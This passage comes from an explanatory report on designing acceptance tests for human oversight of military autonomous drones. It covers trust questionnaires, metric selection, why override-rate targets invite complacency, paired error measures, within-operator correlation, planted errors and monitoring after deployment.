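With help from experienced soldiers at West Point, the Army's academy, the researchers wrote a questionnaire that let respondents choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for actions such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The comparison gives each answer a reference point, which a bare rating of 5 out of 7 lacks. But a soldier may prefer a comrade out of loyalty, or because the comrade is unusually good, and in either case the preference is weak evidence about the machine.

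A factor analysis of answers from 67 soldiers at three of the events produced four factors. Three of them concerned whether the device followed the mission plan and functioned properly, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was odd because positive questions about trust counted negatively towards it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the survey may not clearly measure trust, perhaps because some items were confusing or asked two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but dangerous can't give a single answer to "The robot is accurate and safe" (an invented item). Sixty-seven people is a small sample for a factor analysis, so the odd fourth factor may be partly due to chance.

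The live-fire event could have shown whether trust changes with performance, because the researchers assigned the drone users to three groups whose drones performed at different levels. But the event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users completed a round of practice. The paper reports no trust scores, and its data were still under analysis. Testers can still copy the timing used in the force-on-force exercise, where soldiers answered the questionnaire before training, after training and after missions at two levels of command. Testers who collect ratings only once can't tell whether trust came from the briefing or from use.

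### Choosing a set of measures

A test team can't collect every measure. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) sorted measures into five classes and proposed taking at least one from each. The last column applies this scheme to the drone system.

| Class | What it covers | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | How well the team achieves its goals | Share of vehicles the crew correctly reports |
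| Behaviour of the autonomous platform | Usability, accuracy, reliability, autonomy | Hit rate and false-alarm rate |
| Human behaviour | Attention and information processing | Share of alerts the operator checks |
| Precursors of human behaviour | Workload, self-confidence, fatigue | Workload rating after each hour |
| Collaboration | Trust, shared understanding, coordination | Trust rating |

Pina and colleagues also reviewed their own laboratory's experiments and found that they had tended to pick popular measures that were easy to collect, had neglected attention and collaboration, and had gathered many measures that overlapped. Overlapping measures waste effort, and each added measure raises the risk of a false finding. If a tester compares two identical versions of a system on ten unrelated measures at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there is about a 40 per cent chance that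 at least one difference will appear significant. Related measures raise the risk by less, but they also add less information.

Pina and colleagues' criteria for selecting measures cover the time and money a measure takes, whether it captures the intended concept (construct validity), how much it adds to the other measures, whether it will yield enough observations, and how far it disturbs the task. An override log takes little time or money and disturbs the task little, but it has poor construct validity because workload and self-confidence also affect what operators do. Pina and colleagues recommend inferring trust from people's interactions with a system only when the interface requires active manipulation, not when they mainly supervise. This limits the use of such measures in tests of autonomous systems, whose operators may do little except supervise.

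### A target that complacency can meet

A contract might state that "operators shall override fewer than 5% of decisions", presumably because the buyer wants a system good enough for operators to leave alone. The drone system gets 100 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, so an operator who corrected every error and nothing else would override 10% of outputs and exceed the limit. To stay within it, the operator could override at most 49 of the 1,000, which would leave at least 51 errors uncorrected.

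Operator A, who overrides 87 outputs, also fails. The table shows four invented ways to bring A's rate below the limit.

| | Wrong outputs reversed | Correct outputs reversed | Override rate | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 68 of 100 | 19 of 900 | 8.7% | 51 |
| Better system | 27 of 40 | 20 of 960 | 4.7% | 33 |
| Harder override | 34 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 4.4% | 76 |
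| Busier operator | 38 of 100 | 11 of 900 | 4.9% | 73 |
| Complacent operator | 10 of 100 | 2 of 900 | 1.2% | 92 |

The override rate can fall for several reasons, but only a better system leaves fewer errors than before. A developer could lower the rate by adding two confirmation screens that make overriding harder, and a commander could lower it by assigning a second drone that keeps the operator busier. Complacency requires no action from anyone, and it produces the lowest override rate while doing the most harm to the mission. A developer could also pass by adding 1,000 easy scenes in which A had nothing to correct, since 87 overrides in 2,000 outputs is 4.4 per cent.

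The Department of Defense describes this problem with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It advises policy writers to specify outcomes, decisions and processes instead of particular metrics. But an acceptance test still needs some numbers, so the task is to choose ones that are hard to improve without improving the system or how people use it.

### Rewriting the requirement as paired measures

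Overrides of wrong outputs and overrides of correct outputs make a better pair, because most cheap ways of improving one figure damage the other. A revised requirement could read:

*On an independent test set in which 10 per cent of outputs are wrong, operators shall reverse at least 60 per cent of wrong outputs and at most 3 per cent of correct outputs. Testers shall record trust and workload ratings after every 25 outputs.*

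The original system with operator A passes, with the operator rejecting 68 per cent of wrong outputs and 2.1 per cent of correct ones. The cases with the harder override, the busier operator and the complacent operator all fail because the operator rejects too few wrong outputs, even though they also reject very few correct ones. An operator who rejected everything would catch every error but fail for rejecting too many correct outputs.

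The limits should come from what the mission can tolerate. At exactly 60 and 3 per cent, the number of errors left in 1,000 outputs is:

*100 × (1 − 0.60) + 900 × 0.03 = 67*

A buyer who can accept only 40 errors after the operator's corrections needs stricter limits or a more accurate system. The contract should also state the maximum number of errors left, because an operator can fail a percentage limit even when that number has fallen. If an update removes the obvious errors, the ones that remain will be harder to spot. Suppose the system then makes 40 errors and the operator catches 20 of them, while still reversing 20 correct outputs. The operator would have caught only 50 per cent of the errors and so would fail the 60 per cent limit, although the number of errors left had fallen from 51 to 40.

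An independent body should choose the test scenes, because a developer could pick ones with errors that anyone would notice. The body should also report alerts and silences separately.

The trust and workload ratings help to explain a failure. If operators reverse fewer wrong outputs while their trust stays level and their reported workload climbs, they probably have too much to do. If they reverse fewer while their trust rises and the system has not improved, complacency is more likely, and a briefing on the system's weak points may help more than a lighter workload. If neither rating changes, testers should look for a change in the interface or the rules. The trust rating should have no pass mark, since a low score may be justified.

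### Twelve operators are not 1,200 observations

Suppose twelve operators each make 100 decisions. The log holds 1,200 decisions, but some operators are more sceptical, skilled or tired than others, so decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another. Statisticians express this as a within-operator correlation, *ρ*. With *m* decisions per operator, the effective number of independent observations is:

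*effective number = total decisions / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]*

*with ρ = 0.1: 1,200 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 110*

If *ρ* were 0, all 1,200 decisions would count in full. If it were 1, each operator would always do the same thing and the test would hold only 12 observations. More decisions from the same people hardly help:

| Operators | Decisions each | Total decisions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
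| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 110 |
| 12 | 200 | 2,400 | 115 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 203 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 414 |

However long the test lasts, twelve operators with this correlation can never supply more than 120 effective observations (12 / 0.1).

Treating the operators' decisions as independent can change the result of an acceptance test. Suppose the twelve operators override 3 per cent of outputs, and the limit is 5 per cent. A tester who assumes independence would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 4.1 per cent and pass the system. With 110 effective observations, the interval is about 1.1 to 8.1 per cent, which includes the 5 per cent limit, so the test is inconclusive.

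The paired requirement is even harder to prove, because wrong outputs are scarce. If 10 of each operator's 100 outputs are wrong, the test contains 120 wrong outputs but only about 63 effective ones (120 / 1.9). If operators reverse 68 per cent of the wrong outputs, the interval runs from about 56 to 78 per cent, so the test can't show that the true figure is at least 60 per cent.

The correlation may well exceed 0.1. In Wu and colleagues' survey of software developers, differences between people explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in answers about AI agents' autonomy. A correlation of that size between decisions by the same operator would reduce the 1,200 decisions to an effective sample size of 42. Testers should estimate the correlation from a pilot trial before deciding how many operators they need.

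Scenes cause a similar problem. If all twelve operators judge the same 100 scenes, one well-camouflaged lorry may fool all of them, and the log will record twelve failures with a single cause. Testers can give operators different scenes, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between operators and between scenes. Stable differences between operators matter much less when the same people try both versions of a system.

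### Operators, stakes and planted errors

Extra operators are useful only if they resemble the people who will use the system. A developer's own engineers know its weak points and may catch errors that a new crew would miss. Students have neither the training nor the habits of the intended users. Volunteers may be keener on new technology than a crew that is assigned the system. Test operators should come from the units that will receive the system, with the training those units will get, and the test report should state their experience. If the system will go to both veterans and recruits, the test should include enough of each to report their results separately.

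Risk is harder to reproduce, because nobody can expose a test crew to a real attack to see whether it believes an alert. The Army researchers progressed from a tabletop wargame to live fire. Each step made the trial more realistic but also more fragile, as the broken drones showed. Simulators can present the same emergency to every operator, but the Department of Defense warns that people under stress may not respond as predictably as assumed.

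Testers can at least give errors real consequences. A false alert could send a real patrol on an hour's drive, and a missed vehicle could count against the crew in an exercise it wants to win. These consequences discourage careless acceptance, though they are much milder than those in combat. Testers can also run the same scenes with low and moderate stakes. If operators' behaviour changes a lot between the two, it may change again in service.

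A reliable system may make too few errors during a test to show how operators handle them, so testers may have to introduce some. The Defense Department's guidebook recommends giving software invalid inputs and simulating lost connections to see whether it fails safely. It describes this mainly as a software test, but testers can also use these failures to see whether operators notice them and what they do next.

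Planting errors makes the system seem less accurate to operators than it really is. Suppose testers turn 10 of each operator's 90 correct outputs into errors. The number of wrong outputs doubles from 120 to 240, but the effective number rises only from about 63 to 83, and the system's apparent accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. Operators with calibrated trust would then trust it less than they should trust the real system. Doubling the number of operators instead would give about 126 effective wrong outputs without changing the accuracy. Planting errors is better suited to rare and serious failures, which would still be too rare to study with extra operators.

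The planted errors also need to look like the system's own. If a lorry vanishes mid-screen, the test measures whether operators notice a glitch, not whether they catch an ordinary miss. Operators who suspect a trick will watch more closely than they would in service. Testers should therefore plant the most important failure early, after enough normal running for habits to form, and analyse it separately from later ones. They should also tell operators afterwards which errors were planted, because otherwise a crew may distrust the real system in service on account of those errors.

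### Measuring again after acceptance

Even a well-designed test covers only one version of the software, one group of operators and a limited range of conditions. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing prepared for the Defense Department's test office, urge replacing the single test event with a process that begins at the start of a system's life. The Department of Defense notes that traditional procurement is based on the assumption that a system stays the same after delivery. It expects autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, partly because many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear before then.

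Operators also change, and a crew that checked most alerts during the test may check few of them after six quiet months. In service, an override log can't show which overrides were right, because nobody knows the correct answer for every scene. Reviewers can label a random sample of outputs afterwards. Among 500 outputs from the drone system, about 50 would be wrong, which is enough for a rough estimate of both paired measures if the sample covers many operators. Reviewers should not see the operator's decision, since it could influence their judgement.

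A software update can make earlier evidence obsolete even when it improves the system. For example, raising the drone's alert threshold reduces its total errors but more than doubles the number of vehicles it misses. Operators who learned that no alert nearly always meant no vehicle will overlook more vehicles than before, and their trust ratings may rise because they notice fewer errors.

Developers who release software frequently can run automated tests on each version, but those tests don't show how people will respond to it. Repeating the full acceptance test every week would be impossible. A buyer could instead require a short trial whenever an update changes the alert threshold, the display or the pattern of errors. Operators who know the old version would try the update on new scenes of similar difficulty. If they catch fewer of the system's errors than before, the buyer can hold back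 the update or retrain the operators. The same trial makes sense when the mission changes, since a drone that moves from open desert to a city will make different errors even if its software stays the same.

Monitoring in service also has drawbacks. The Defense Department's guidebook lists disruption to operations, staff time and concerns about data security and privacy. Operators who expect their commanders to judge them on every override may also override less, or reverse doubtful outputs only to look attentive. Storing the logs under code numbers, as with questionnaires, would reduce that pressure.
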